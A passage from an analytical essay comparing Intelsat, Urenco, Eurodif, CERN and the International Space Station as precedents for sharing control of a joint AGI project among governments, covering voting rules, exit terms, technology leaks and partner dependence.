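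Unanimity can also hide disagreement. In *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, a set of papers from inside the US government, Doyle and Miller (1968) write that the 1964 negotiators had reached a consensus without voting, which required either real agreement or the "willingness of those thought to be in the minority to be silent". The same could have been true in the committee. Measuring the smaller members' influence would require knowing which proposals Comsat changed or dropped before a vote.

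The renegotiation is better evidence, because there the smaller members openly asked for something that the United States did not want to give.

### The promise to renegotiate

The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States then had three months to call a conference. The members would aim to have new terms in force by January 1970. But the interim agreement would continue until a new one replaced it, so the United States would keep its majority if the talks failed, which gave it a reason to drag them out. The permanent terms came into force in February 1973, three years late.

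In October 1967 the United States proposed capping each member at 50% of the votes and requiring a two-thirds majority for every substantive decision. Since it expected to hold more than a third of the votes for years, it would have kept its veto. It also wanted to keep Comsat as manager, with more foreign staff. Recalling the negotiations in an oral history, Abbott Washburn described the Intelsat of those years as very much a creature of the United States. The main question was whether and how to make it more international.

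A year later the European governments demanded that the largest members should not be able to force through or block a decision alone or in groups of two or three. Doyle and Miller concluded that the United States could not get a permanent veto. They suggested trading it for something useful, such as an assurance that Comsat would remain manager for a set number of years. They preferred a rule against vetoes by one or two members to a cut in American votes, because the rule would leave the United States with all its votes for passing decisions. They also thought the rule would do little harm, since the United States could almost certainly find two other members unwilling to overrule it on an important question.

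The Europeans got almost exactly what they had asked for. The permanent terms, in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), put a board of governors in charge of the network. The board could pass a decision with the support of either at least four governors holding two thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, whatever their votes. So three governors could neither pass a decision alone nor block one.

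| | Interim terms, from 1964 | Permanent terms, from 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61% at first, never below 50.6% | No more than 40% |
| Ordinary decisions of substance | The United States could pass them alone | The United States needed at least three other governors |
| Important decisions | The United States could block them alone | The United States needed three other governors to block |
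| Manager | Comsat | Intelsat's own staff, after Comsat's contract ended in 1979 |

Votes now depended on each member's actual use of the network for international and similar services. If a governor's share exceeded 40%, the others divided the excess equally. On a board of 21, a governor with 52% would have lost 12 percentage points, and each of the other 20 would have gained 0.6 points. That would double the votes of a governor with 0.6% but add little to the votes of one with 10%.

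Comsat received a final six-year contract, as Doyle and Miller had suggested asking for in exchange for the veto. This result closely fits such a trade, but does not prove that the two sides made it.

All member states also met in an assembly, and their telecommunications organisations in a separate meeting. Every member had one vote in each. The assembly could approve amendments and confirm the director general, but on general policy it could mostly just make recommendations. This was close to Doyle and Miller's earlier advice to give the assembly anything that raised its prestige without taking the basic decisions away from the board.

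The United States could have blocked the permanent agreement, which needed the support of members holding two thirds of the quotas to come into force, because it held more than half. If it had refused, the interim terms would have continued. It gave up its majority six years before Europe could launch a satellite with its own rocket. The outside-options model explains this poorly, since it predicts that partners win better terms once they can work alone. The promise of 1964 seems to have had some influence on the decision.

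But keeping the majority had become less valuable to the United States. The members had already chosen the satellite type and, in 1969, completed the first global network, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Refusing to give up the majority would also have undermined the United States' attempt to win foreign goodwill, a large part of why it had started the project. By 1971, when the members agreed on the permanent terms, the United States would have been refusing most of the 85 countries that Katkin's *Communication Breakdown* counts as founders of the permanent organisation.

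### Leaving, and competing without leaving

A member could leave on three months' notice under both agreements. Under the interim terms, it still had to pay its share of contracts the committee had already signed, and the committee set the amount if the two could not agree. The remaining members took over its quota, but the withdrawal article did not provide for buying out its share of the satellites. Comsat (1969) advised that the permanent terms could replace the interim ones without every member's consent, but only if members that did not join the new agreement received a fair settlement.

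The permanent terms required a financial settlement with any member that left. A member also lost its votes as soon as it gave notice, so it could not obstruct the others during its last three months. The assembly could remove a state that broke its obligations.

The treaty record up to 1981 shows one withdrawal. The Republic of China, the government in Taiwan, gave notice in September 1976 and left in December. The People's Republic of China joined the following August. The withdrawal was probably due to a dispute over who represented China rather than over satellites, so it is weak evidence about whether the exit rules could have stopped a member with a better alternative from leaving.

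The permanent terms let any member set up a separate satellite system without leaving Intelsat, after consulting the other members. For a domestic system, the board would check whether its signals and orbits were compatible with Intelsat's. For an international system, the assembly would also consider whether it would do Intelsat significant economic harm. Each body had six months to respond and could only make recommendations. Military systems were exempt.

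This was a large concession, because the members had founded Intelsat to run a single global system. Canada launched a domestic satellite in 1972 and the United States in 1974. European countries agreed to form their own regional organisation, Eutelsat, in 1977, and launched its first satellite in 1983. In 1984 President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat internationally. These countries stayed in Intelsat and kept their votes while they built or licensed its competitors.

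### From treaty organisation to company

Intelsat also faced competition from cables. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988, and during the 1990s cables took over most of the telephone traffic between fixed points that had been the core of Intelsat's business. *Does Intelsat Face Effective Competition in the Provision of its Services* (Pfeifenberger and Houthakker, 1996) found that Intelsat's market shares were falling rapidly worldwide and in every kind of service.

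Intelsat had to charge all users the same rate for the same type of service. When competition forced it to cut prices for rich countries, it had to cut them for poor countries too, although they had fewer alternatives. This helped the poor countries but gave the rich ones less reason to keep supporting the arrangement. The United States also lost its original motive for supporting it when the Cold War ended. Intelsat's general counsel argued in 1995 that telecommunications was no longer a fledgling industry that needed governments as patrons (Wear (1995), in *INTELSAT*).

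In 1998 Intelsat transferred five satellites to a new Dutch company that would compete with it, and in 2001 the members moved the rest of the network to a private company. The preamble of the amended *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971) gives increased competition as the reason. A small organisation of member states remained to make sure the company maintained global coverage, served countries that depended on it and gave all users fair access.

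The states no longer voted on how to run the satellites, but they could still take the company to arbitration. They also required that, if the company went bankrupt, only a successor that accepted the same public obligations could use its radio frequencies and orbital positions.

Joint control of Intelsat ended because it was no longer worth much to the members. They used their own procedures to close the arrangement, without any partner seizing the network or a deadlock stopping it, which makes this a clear case of orderly renegotiation.

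### How far Intelsat can serve as a model for AI

MacAskill and Hadshar argue that Intelsat shows a leading state and its allies can both gain when the leader shares a commercially and strategically important technology. They apply this to the case where governments build AGI together, but do not claim that governments should. Intelsat took two years to set up after Congress created Comsat, and reached global coverage five years later. It then had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. The Soviet rival, Intersputnik, stayed small.

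Intelsat is good evidence that such a project can start quickly and work well. It is much weaker evidence that shared control would survive a member's attempt to take over, because a satellite network gave no member the means to dominate the others. If the United States had seized every satellite in 1970, it would still have needed a French ground station to connect a satellite call to Paris. France could have refused and gone back to cables and radio. But a state that seized a trained AI system could run it on its own chips without help from its former partners. MacAskill and Hadshar leave open whether members could enforce their agreements if one of them gained a decisive advantage.

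MacAskill and Hadshar do discuss how Intelsat differs from AI in its military uses. Armed forces built separate satellite systems for their secret communications, so Intelsat's members never had to share control of the most sensitive uses. A general AI system could do commercial and military work with the same model weights. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest limiting membership to close allies, or giving only the founders full access to the technology. Either measure would make leaks less likely, but neither would protect the founders from one another.

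The United States could promise to give up power in Intelsat later because it expected its lead to shrink anyway. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that it might be less willing to do this if it expected its lead in AI to grow. MacAskill's later plan for an "Intelsat for AGI" would have members renegotiate within five years of AGI's arrival, when the leading state may need its partners least.

Intelsat could also tolerate competitors, because a separate European satellite took some of its business but put nobody in danger. If the members of a joint AI project could each build a frontier system after six months of non-binding consultation, the project could not slow down without falling behind its own members.

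MacAskill and Hadshar reply to some of these doubts that the United States depends more on allies for AI than it did for satellites, mainly because of chips. They accept that this could change if the United States developed its own chip industry or had already bought enough chips. Ground stations gave members more durable leverage, because every call needed one at each end. To protect its partners similarly, an AI project would need to give each one control of something the system needs continuously, such as electricity for part of its computing or a key that the partner must keep renewing.

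## Urenco and Eurodif: two ways to share uranium enrichment

Unlike Intelsat's satellites, uranium enrichment can give a member the means to threaten the others. Two groups of countries decided to share it anyway in the 1970s. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that splits easily, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco expansion plans to fuel nuclear growth* (2026), and enrichment raises that share to between 3% and 5% for most power stations. The same process can continue to around 90%, which is enough for a bomb.

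Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany founded Urenco in 1970 as equal partners, and the company still enriches uranium in all three countries. France set up Eurodif in 1973 with several minority partners and one large plant in the south of France. Iran lent France a billion dollars and acquired an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif, but never received any uranium from it.

### Three equal partners

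All three Urenco countries had worked on the gas centrifuge, a machine that spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms collect near the wall. In March 1970 they signed the Treaty of Almelo, published in the UK government's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1971). The treaty gave each country, or a company it chose, the right to an equal stake. Today the British and Dutch governments each own a third, and the German utilities E.ON and RWE split the rest, according to Urenco's *GRI Index 2025*.

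A Joint Committee of the three governments supervises the company. Each government has one vote, and every decision must be unanimous. The committee decides on exports, on any transfer of designs outside the three countries, on changes in ownership and on sites for major plants. It can also issue directives that the company must carry out.

A refusal therefore leaves most things as they are. The plants can keep running without a vote, but no design, centrifuge or enriched uranium may leave the three countries until all three agree. That is a cautious default for a technology that could spread. It would help less if one partner thought the plants themselves had become dangerous, because the committee could order them to stop only if the other two agreed. That partner could still use its own regulators to close the plant on its own soil.

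Unanimity might also have let one partner leave another short of enriched uranium by blocking expansion. The treaty guards against this by requiring the company to try to fill every order from customers in the three countries. If money is the obstacle, the customer's government can pay whatever the company and the other partners won't, and the company then has to fill the order. The committee must still approve the site of any major new plant.

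No partner may exploit the centrifuge commercially on its own. A partner that wants to start new research for commercial use must first offer the programme to the joint company, and it may go ahead alone only if the company has not accepted within four months. It must later offer the company the results too. These rules slow the growth of a partner's outside option, because the partner can't develop a better centrifuge in secret and then leave with it.

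After ten years, any partner could leave on one year's notice, so exit has been possible since 1981. A departing partner would still be bound by the rules on secrecy, inspections and weapons until the partners agreed on replacements, but the ban on competing would not automatically continue. The official treaty register, the Dutch government's *Agreement between the Kingdom of the Netherlands, the Federal Republic of Germany*, lists the same three parties and no withdrawal.

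The partners were less equal at first than the treaty suggests. The British government told parliament that the first plants would be at Capenhurst in England and Almelo in the Netherlands, according to Hansard (1969). Their combined capacity would be 350 tonnes a year of separative work, a measure of how much enriching a plant does. West Germany had no plant until Gronau opened in 1985. Gronau's capacity is now about 3,400 tonnes a year, nearly ten times the original total, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* (2026).

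The three national companies also kept much of their work separate until they merged their operations in 1993. That partly fits the hold-up model, in which partners with mutual vetoes duplicate each other's work. But they still built the plants, and the right to have an order filled by paying for it probably helped.

### Brazil, a failed sale and submarine fuel

In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight nuclear reactors, along with the technology to enrich and reprocess their fuel. By most accounts Brazil wanted centrifuges, but West Germany's partners would not release the design. Brazil had to accept the jet nozzle, a less proven method that German engineers had developed outside Urenco.

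The partners argued again over whether Urenco should supply enriched uranium for the Brazilian reactors. Members of the Dutch parliament worried that Brazil would extract plutonium from the used fuel, and the Dutch government withheld its consent. Britain and West Germany wanted to honour the contract and pressed the Dutch to agree. The Dutch government consented in 1978, with conditions on how Brazil would store any plutonium.

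The Dutch had a formal veto over both the design and the fuel, but used it more successfully over the design, where their partners could more easily accept a refusal. When the Dutch refused to release a design, West Germany lost part of one sale. Refusing the fuel would have damaged Urenco's reputation as a supplier while it was still looking for customers, and might have persuaded the other two partners to expand without the Dutch.

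In the 2010s the owners tried to sell the company. Germany had decided to give up nuclear power, so E.ON and RWE had little reason to keep their shares. The Dutch government cited the German companies' plans as one reason to sell its own shares, provided it could protect nuclear safety, energy supplies and the rules against spreading nuclear weapons (*government wishes to sell shares in urenco*, 2013). The British government also decided to sell, and *The Telegraph* said the whole company could be worth $13.7 billion, according to Mining.com's *British government to sell stake in Urenco*.

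The German government owned no shares, but the treaty gave it a veto because the Joint Committee must approve any change in the company's composition. According to a press log kept by the WISE Uranium Project, the government told the German parliament that it would accept new shareholders only after the countries had agreed on a legal framework to protect the technology. In December 2013, experts at a Dutch parliamentary hearing doubted the plan on security and economic grounds.

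The sale never happened, and the same owners still held the same thirds in June 2026, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Urenco Ltd* (2026). Because the sale required unanimity, each government had time to raise objections, but none is known to have formally vetoed it. The market for enrichment had weakened after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, so a disappointing price may have mattered as much as the treaty.

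In June 2026, Britain made a more sensitive request, asking Urenco to help it make fuel for military reactors. British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. Britain stopped making its own in 1962 and has since relied on the United States, which no longer produces any either (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program*, 2026).

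The Treaty of Almelo forbids the joint company from making weapons-grade uranium for bombs, but does not mention submarines. Its broader ban on helping a country acquire nuclear weapons is meant to prevent new nuclear powers from emerging, and Britain already had the bomb in 1970. The panel concludes that Britain could build a separate military plant and that the Joint Committee would have no explicit power to stop it.

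The partners could also block the plant through the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), a separate firm that makes the centrifuges. Urenco owns half of ETC and the French company Orano owns the other half, so the Dutch, German or French government could instruct its representatives there to vote against supplying the machines. The vote would happen inside a company, so the public might never learn how anyone voted.

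The Dutch government seems unlikely to object. It told parliament that Urenco had to cooperate and that the British plan would contribute to the security of the Netherlands and its allies. Germany had made no public statement by July. The panel expects the project to go ahead, because France also makes its submarine fuel from uranium enriched with ETC centrifuges.

Britain has more freedom under the treaty than its two equal partners, which gave up nuclear weapons. The Dutch and Germans accept this partly because they depend on British forces for their defence. Their consent shows they trust Britain's intentions, but it is little evidence of whether they could stop Britain if that trust ended.

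In November 2026, German newspapers reported that the German government wanted to buy the third of Urenco that E.ON and RWE own. The government and both companies declined to comment, according to taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (2026). *Tysklands energiplan* (Stenlund, 2026) cites a *Handelsblatt* report that the price would be about €4 billion and that Britain had asked Germany to act because American buyers were interested. In 2013, Britain had wanted to sell its own share.

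The company is also worth more to its owners now. Its order book grew 28% in six months to €27.3 billion in mid-2026, according to Urenco's *Interim Financial Statements* (2026). It grew partly because data centres need electricity.

### The designs that A. Q. Khan took

Urenco's voting rules did not protect its technology from Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. From 1972 he worked in Amsterdam for FDO, an engineering firm that did research for Urenco's Dutch partner. In late 1974 he spent about two weeks at Almelo translating documents on advanced German centrifuges into Dutch. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 and did not come back. By then he had copied centrifuge designs and collected the names of companies that supplied the parts.

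Pakistan based its first centrifuges on Dutch and German designs and used them to enrich uranium for weapons. It tested nuclear bombs in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Urenco needed the consent of all three governments to send those designs to Pakistan legally, but Khan could get them through a job that brought him near the documents. The treaty set common secrecy rules, but each country was responsible for applying them to its own staff and subcontractors, so the safety of West Germany's designs depended on Dutch security. In 1983, a Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not properly served him with a summons.

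The partnership put German secrets in more buildings, and in front of more people, than West Germany would have needed for its own work, though a national programme might also have leaked.

Khan's drawings saved Pakistan years of research, but Pakistan still had to make or buy thousands of very precise machines. The time this took gave governments some chance to stop its suppliers. Someone who stole model weights would face a much shorter delay, or none.

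After Khan, the partners became more careful with newcomers. Urenco's American plant uses its centrifuges as "black boxes", so the Americans can run the machines but can't study how to make them. An AI project that gave only its founders full access to the technology, as MacAskill and Hadshar suggest, would be similar. Its junior members would be less able to continue the work if the founders cut them off, which was roughly Iran's position in Eurodif.

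### Iran's tenth of a French plant

Eurodif's plant at Tricastin, in the Rhône valley, used gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. The process used most of the electricity from three nearby nuclear reactors. France had developed the process for its weapons programme, and French staff ran the plant.

Iran, then under the shah, joined in February 1975. It agreed to lend $1 billion to the French Atomic Energy Commission, with a repayment guarantee from the French state, according to *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif*, a French court report. Iran's atomic energy organisation would have a 10% interest in Eurodif through a new company, Sofidif. The stake entitled it to a tenth of the plant's output.

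Iran held its 10% of Eurodif through Sofidif, a company it owned with France. The Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* quotes a report that lists Eurodif's owners as France with 28%, Italy and Sofidif with 25% each, and Belgium and Spain with 11% each. Iran owned 40% of Sofidif and France owned the other 60%, so Iran's share of Eurodif was 40% of 25%, or 10%. If votes followed shares and the French majority decided how Sofidif voted, France would have controlled 53% of Eurodif's votes, including Iran's 10%, while owning only 43% of the company.

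Iran also took 20% of Coredif, a consortium to study a second plant. Eurodif owned 51% of Coredif, so Iran's total interest, direct and indirect, was about 25%. The partners never built the plant.

### The revolution and the settlement

After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government repudiated the agreements. It had little interest in nuclear power at first and wanted its loan back. *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif* (2021), a summary of an April 1982 ruling, describes how Eurodif and Sofidif sued for damages and obtained a freeze on the money that France owed Iran. The courts had to decide whether Iran's immunity as a foreign state protected that money. In 1984 France's highest civil court ruled that courts could set aside this immunity if the funds belonged to the same commercial activity as the claim.

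Iran's large loan gave France leverage over Iran, although such a loan might be expected to give the lender some power. French courts could hold on to the repayments while French companies pursued their own claims.

Politics then mattered as much as law. In the mid-1980s, armed groups close to Iran were holding French hostages in Lebanon, and France wanted Iran's help to free them. France began repaying the loan in 1986, before the court cases ended. Iran's leverage then came from its ties to those groups, not from its rights as a shareholder.

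Iran and France reached a final settlement at the end of 1991. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran received $1.6 billion in total for the loan and interest, and French firms received compensation for their losses, partly through an export insurer. American prices were by then about two and a half times their 1975 level, so after inflation Iran got back less than it had lent.

By then Iran had changed its mind about nuclear power and wanted enriched uranium under the original contract. France replied that the contract had expired in 1990. According to a French text reposted by the website Akhbarboom, apparently from an official source, the 1991 agreements gave Iran no access to the technology and no right to take uranium. Sofidif could sit on Eurodif's supervisory board and pass on dividends.

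| | What Iran had in 1975 | What it had after the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | $1 billion owed to it, with a French guarantee | $1.6 billion repaid, with interest |
| Shares | 40% of Sofidif, equal to 10% of Eurodif | The same |
| Enriched uranium | A right to a tenth of the output | No deliveries and no right to any |
| Technology | An investor's share in a plant that French staff ran | No access |
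| Influence | A minority inside Sofidif | Still a minority, with no practical say over supply |

Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as a reason for enriching uranium at home. It can't have been the only reason, because Iran began buying centrifuge technology from Khan's network in 1987, several years before France refused to revive the contract. The centrifuges Iran later built were derived from designs Khan had taken from Urenco.

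### Was it the plant or the politics?

From 1985, each Urenco partner had a plant on its own soil and engineers who understood centrifuges, which it would have kept in a serious quarrel. Iran had a share certificate, a loan and a contract, all of which depended on decisions in France. This difference is a good reason to distribute a joint AI project's data centres among its members, but several other differences could also explain why Iran fared so badly.

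Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany were allies throughout, while France and Iran became bitter opponents. Eurodif's other minority partners, Belgium, Italy and Spain, also relied on a plant in France, and France supplied them with uranium. Spain was not yet in NATO or the European Community when it joined Eurodif. Depending on a host country therefore doesn't by itself lead to a cut-off, but it leaves a minority partner with little protection if relations go bad. Relations between the Urenco countries have never gone bad enough to test whether their vetoes would hold.

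Iran's own choices also contributed to this outcome. It repudiated the agreements first, and for most of the 1980s it demanded money rather than uranium. France refused deliveries only after Iran had spent years outside the arrangement, so Eurodif is weak evidence that a host will cheat a partner that keeps its commitments. But Iran's change of policy led to a permanent loss of the uranium because the plant was in France. A country with its own plant could have shut it in 1979 and tried to restart it in 1990 without France's permission.

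West Germany complicates the argument from geography, because it stayed an equal partner for fourteen years without a plant. It had its own centrifuge designs and a strong engineering industry, so it could have built one. That know-how probably protected it the way a plant protected Britain and the Netherlands. A member of an AI project that hosted a data centre but had nobody who could run it would be weaker than West Germany was in 1975.

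The technology limited what the founders could offer, too. A centrifuge plant contains thousands of small machines, so Urenco could divide its capacity between countries and add more when customers wanted it. A diffusion plant was economical only if it was enormous, so France could not have given each investor a small one.

France eventually wanted centrifuges too. Areva, the company that became Orano, was keen to replace the diffusion plant as soon as possible, according to the preamble of the Treaty of Cardiff, published by the UK government. The treaty let Areva into the centrifuge business and took effect on 1 July 2006, according to a copy held by the Dutch archive Laka. World Nuclear News reported in *EU funding for French enrichment plant expansion* that the diffusion plant closed in June 2012, after a centrifuge plant opened to replace it. France, which had a large reactor fleet and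 long experience of enrichment, obtained half of the company that makes the centrifuges, while Iran, which had contributed money, got a minority share of Eurodif.

Urenco's partners shared their technology, which protected them from one another but also made it easier to leak. Khan could reach German designs because the Dutch were real partners who needed to read them. Eurodif kept its technology away from Iran, which a government worried about the spread of nuclear weapons would count as a success. Founders of a joint AI project would face the same choice over whether to share the model's weights, since a partner with its own copy is harder to push out but easier to steal from.

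## CERN and the International Space Station: projects that outlasted political breaks

The governments behind Urenco have always been allies, but American and Russian crews have kept the International Space Station running together through Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, kept its accelerators working while it lost two members, regained one of them and cut its ties with Russian institutes.

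### One state, one vote

Twelve European states founded CERN under a treaty they agreed in 1953. Each member has one vote in the governing Council but pays in proportion to its national income. The current rules are in CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), as revised in 1971.

| Decision | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary matters | More than half of the members voting |
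| Budgets | Two thirds of the members voting |
| New programmes, the scale of contributions, choosing or dismissing a director-general, expelling a member | Two thirds of all members |
| Admitting a member | All members |
| Amending the convention | Written acceptance by all members |

CERN had 24 members in 2024. Sixteen could approve a new programme, and nine could block one. Germany pays about a fifth of the budget but has only one of the 24 votes. MacAskill's plan for an AI project, by contrast, would give the United States a majority of the votes.

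Large members accept this partly because the convention limits what the others can make them pay for. Each state must join at least one of the basic programmes, but it chooses which programmes to join, and it pays for and votes on only those. The Council can also cap any member's share of a programme's cost, and every state in the programme can then veto a change to the cap. In 1968 Britain declined to join CERN's next big accelerator because of the cost, but it stayed in CERN and joined the project two years later.

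A CERN member that wants to leave must give notice, and its membership ends at the close of the following financial year. A state that gave notice at any time in 2027 would remain a member until the end of 2028. CERN's convention does not provide for buying out a departing member's share. If CERN closed, any surplus would go only to the states that were still members.

### Why leaving CERN changes so little

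Yugoslavia, a founding member of CERN, left in 1961 because it could not afford the contributions. Spain joined that year, left at the end of the decade, mainly over money, and rejoined in 1983. In 2009 Austria's science minister announced that Austria would leave to spend the money on other research. The chancellor overruled him within two weeks.

None of these states could have become a rival by leaving. The accelerators lie in tunnels under the French-Swiss border, so a departing member cannot take a share of them. It keeps what its physicists have learned, but others have access to that knowledge too, because the convention requires CERN to publish its results and forbids work for military purposes. In 1993, CERN also put the software for the World Wide Web, which one of its staff had invented, in the public domain.

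CERN's members learn a lot from working together, but this barely improves their options outside CERN, because they can't do the next experiment without the accelerator. A state that leaves saves its contribution but loses its vote. The remaining members lose some money, but the departure doesn't expose anything they need to keep secret.

### The break with Russia

Russia had observer status at CERN and a cooperation agreement, but was never a member. Formal collaboration with its institutes dated back to 1967, so the relationship had survived much of the Cold War. In March 2022, two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, the CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status. It also stopped exchanges of money, materials and staff, according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*.

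The agreement ran for five years at a time and renewed automatically unless one side gave six months' notice. In June 2022 the Council declared that it intended to let the agreement lapse, and in December 2023 it confirmed that cooperation would end on 30 November 2024 (CERN, 2023). Russian scientists could stay if they worked for an institute outside Russia.

About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia had worked with CERN before the invasion, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Around 90 found new posts in Europe or the United States that let them continue. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to their data for a year. CERN and its partners had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running the experiments, about 0.2% of CERN's annual budget. They also had to replace 50 million francs' worth of promised equipment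 and work. Teams on the experiments spent more than two years handing Russian tasks and know-how to other institutes, and CERN's research director thought the handover had mostly succeeded.

The Council made one large exception, for the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow. It is formally an international organisation, but Russia provides nearly 80% of its budget and 93% of its staff. Several hundred of the 1,000 scientists worked there. The Council kept its agreement with Dubna, though the two are not allowed to start new joint projects. Supporters saw this as a way to keep a channel open, while critics pointed to Dubna's links with institutes sanctioned for helping the Russian military.

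A full member would have been much harder to remove. CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022), which put the Dubna question to the Council, called for a simple majority of the states voting. Expelling a member requires the votes of two thirds of all members, and is allowed only if the member has failed to fulfil its obligations under the convention. Those obligations concern money and cooperation in physics, so a member that invaded a neighbour but kept paying might not have broken them.

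### A station that nobody owns as a whole

The space station has five partners: the United States, Russia, Canada, Japan and a group of European states acting as one. Their 1998 agreement, published in the Netherlands as *Verdrag tussen Canada, Lidstaten van het Europees Ruimte-Agentschap, Japan, de Russische Federatie* (1998), gives each partner ownership of the parts it provides. Each also keeps legal jurisdiction over its parts and its own nationals on board. The partners mostly pay their own costs and barter services to avoid exchanging money, so they have no large common fund to fight over. (The line between builder and owner is not always neat. Russia built the first module, Zarya, but the United States paid for it and owns it.)

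The United States has the "lead role" in overall management and sets the general safety requirements. The joint management bodies aim for consensus. If the partners can't reach it, separate memoranda between NASA and the other agencies determine who decides. In general, NASA chairs the main board and can settle the matter, but it cannot use that power to take away another partner's rights. Each partner judges whether a proposed use of its own module is peaceful. It may not use that judgement to cut another partner off from shared resources such as power.

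Any partner in the space station may leave on a year's notice. Canada, which supplied the station's robotic arm, accepted the strongest exit clause because it had little power to refuse. If it leaves, it must ensure that the United States can keep using the Canadian equipment, and hand over any drawings, software and spare parts the Americans request, while the two countries negotiate compensation. Russia accepted no such duty, although the United States would have needed Russia's modules far more.

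Those Russian modules matter because the station flies low enough for thin air to slow it down, and without an occasional push it would eventually fall. The agreement assigned raising the orbit to Russia and Europe, not to the United States. European cargo ships did some of this work until 2015, but Russian engines have done most of it. American gyroscopes normally keep the station pointing the right way, and Russian thrusters take over when the gyroscopes reach their limit. In return, large American solar arrays supply most of the station's electricity, including part of what the Russian modules use.

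The dependence has never been complete. When Russia's main service module, Zvezda, ran about two years late in the 1990s, NASA paid for a substitute propulsion module, which it put in storage once Zvezda was in orbit. The dependence also became uneven for a time, because only Russia could carry crews to the station after the United States retired the Space Shuttle in 2011. The price NASA paid for a seat rose from a little over $20 million in 2006 to about $90 million in 2020, much as the hold-up model would predict. The American company SpaceX began flying crews in 2020, and American cargo ships have been able to raise the station's orbit since 2022.

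### Twelve years of leaving

Russian officials have repeatedly said that Russia would leave the station.

| Date | What officials said | What Russia did next |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | Russia would refuse an American request to use the station after 2020 | In February 2015 its space agency agreed to stay until about 2024 |
| July 2022 | Russia had decided to leave "after 2024" | In April 2023 it committed itself to 2028 |
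| August 2025 | The partners would run the station only until 2028 | In July 2026 it agreed to 2030 |

The 2014 threat followed American sanctions over Crimea. The 2022 announcement came eleven days after NASA and Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, had agreed to carry each other's crew members, and both sides went ahead with those flights that autumn. Russia is not known to have ever given the formal year's notice. Giving notice would have begun a withdrawal that brought Russia real losses, while a televised statement risked almost nothing and might win concessions. The other partners were right to wait for the notice, because Russia had the incentive to bluff that Fearon describes.

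Roscosmos announced in July that the International Space Station's operations would be extended to 2030, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026). Телеканал «Звезда»'s *Россия и США договорились продолжить совместную работу на МКС до 2030 года* (2026) reported that the two sides signed no documents. By late October they were discussing 2032, though Russia still planned to start launching its own station in 2028, according to Sputnik's *俄副总理：俄正在与伙伴国讨论国际空间站延期运行至2032年的问题* (2026). The head of Roscosmos said the Americans had asked for the later end date, according to Москва 24's *"Роскосмос" допустил затопление МКС в 2031–2032 годах* (2026). The plan in August was for two Russian ships and one American ship to bring the station down jointly, according to the Russian parliament's newspaper, *Парламентская газета* (2026).

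### Did physical dependence keep them together?

The same governments shared several space projects when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, which allows a rough comparison. Russia withdrew its staff from the European launch site in French Guiana and stopped selling rocket engines to American companies. Europe suspended a joint Mars mission that was due to launch that September. The main project to continue was the space station, whose parts were the hardest for the partners to separate.

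The Mars mission complicates this explanation. Its European rover needed a Russian rocket and landing platform, and without the rover the platform lost its main reason to go to Mars. Europe still broke off the work and accepted a delay of at least six years. Mutual dependence did not keep the mission going while it was still on the ground, where stopping meant delay and expense. On the station, a sudden break could have endangered the crew and left a structure of more than 400 tonnes without reliable control. That partnership seems to have lasted because both sides would have suffered serious losses immediately if it had ended.

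Dependence also can't explain why the United States has stayed so long, because it has needed Russia less since 2020 and still asked for more time. A simpler explanation is that neither country has a replacement ready. If Russia left before its own station was in orbit, its cosmonauts would have no station of their own, and the commercial stations NASA hopes to use are also unfinished.

The partners need each other, but they still don't make decisions together well. NASA and Roscosmos argued for months over what caused small air leaks in the Zvezda module and how to repair them. On 5 June 2026, the leak doubled to about two pounds of air a day while Russia was trying to fix a crack. NASA ordered five astronauts, one of them Russian, into their SpaceX capsule for about two hours in case they had to evacuate, according to South China Morning Post's *Astronauts take shelter as air leaks worsen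 on International Space Station* (2026). Roscosmos said the crew was in no immediate danger. NASA could prepare its capsule to leave, but Russia owned the module and was responsible under the agreement for keeping it working.

A sceptic would say that both projects survived because no partner had much to gain by betraying the others. A country that seized the space station would have gained an ageing laboratory that it could not easily supply, and no power over its rivals. The technology was also fairly safe to share. Russia had already run its own station, Mir, for years, and the space station agreement does not require any partner to hand over data in breach of its national laws. The United States did treat the technology as sensitive when it came to China and kept it out of the project, and China launched the first part of its own station in 2021.

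ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, fits both explanations. Russia is still a partner despite European sanctions, as Euronews reported in September in *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026). Each member builds parts of a single machine, so losing a member would harm the project. The machine is also for research, and no member could use it to dominate the rest.

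The sceptic's explanation is stronger for CERN, which needed very little from Russia. Dependence probably did help the station, because a partner would have lost a lot by carrying out the threats of 2014 and 2022. But that loss only had to outweigh a modest gain. Neither project shows that physical dependence would keep a partner from leaving if it could win a lasting military or economic lead by doing so.

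### What a "CERN for AI" would inherit

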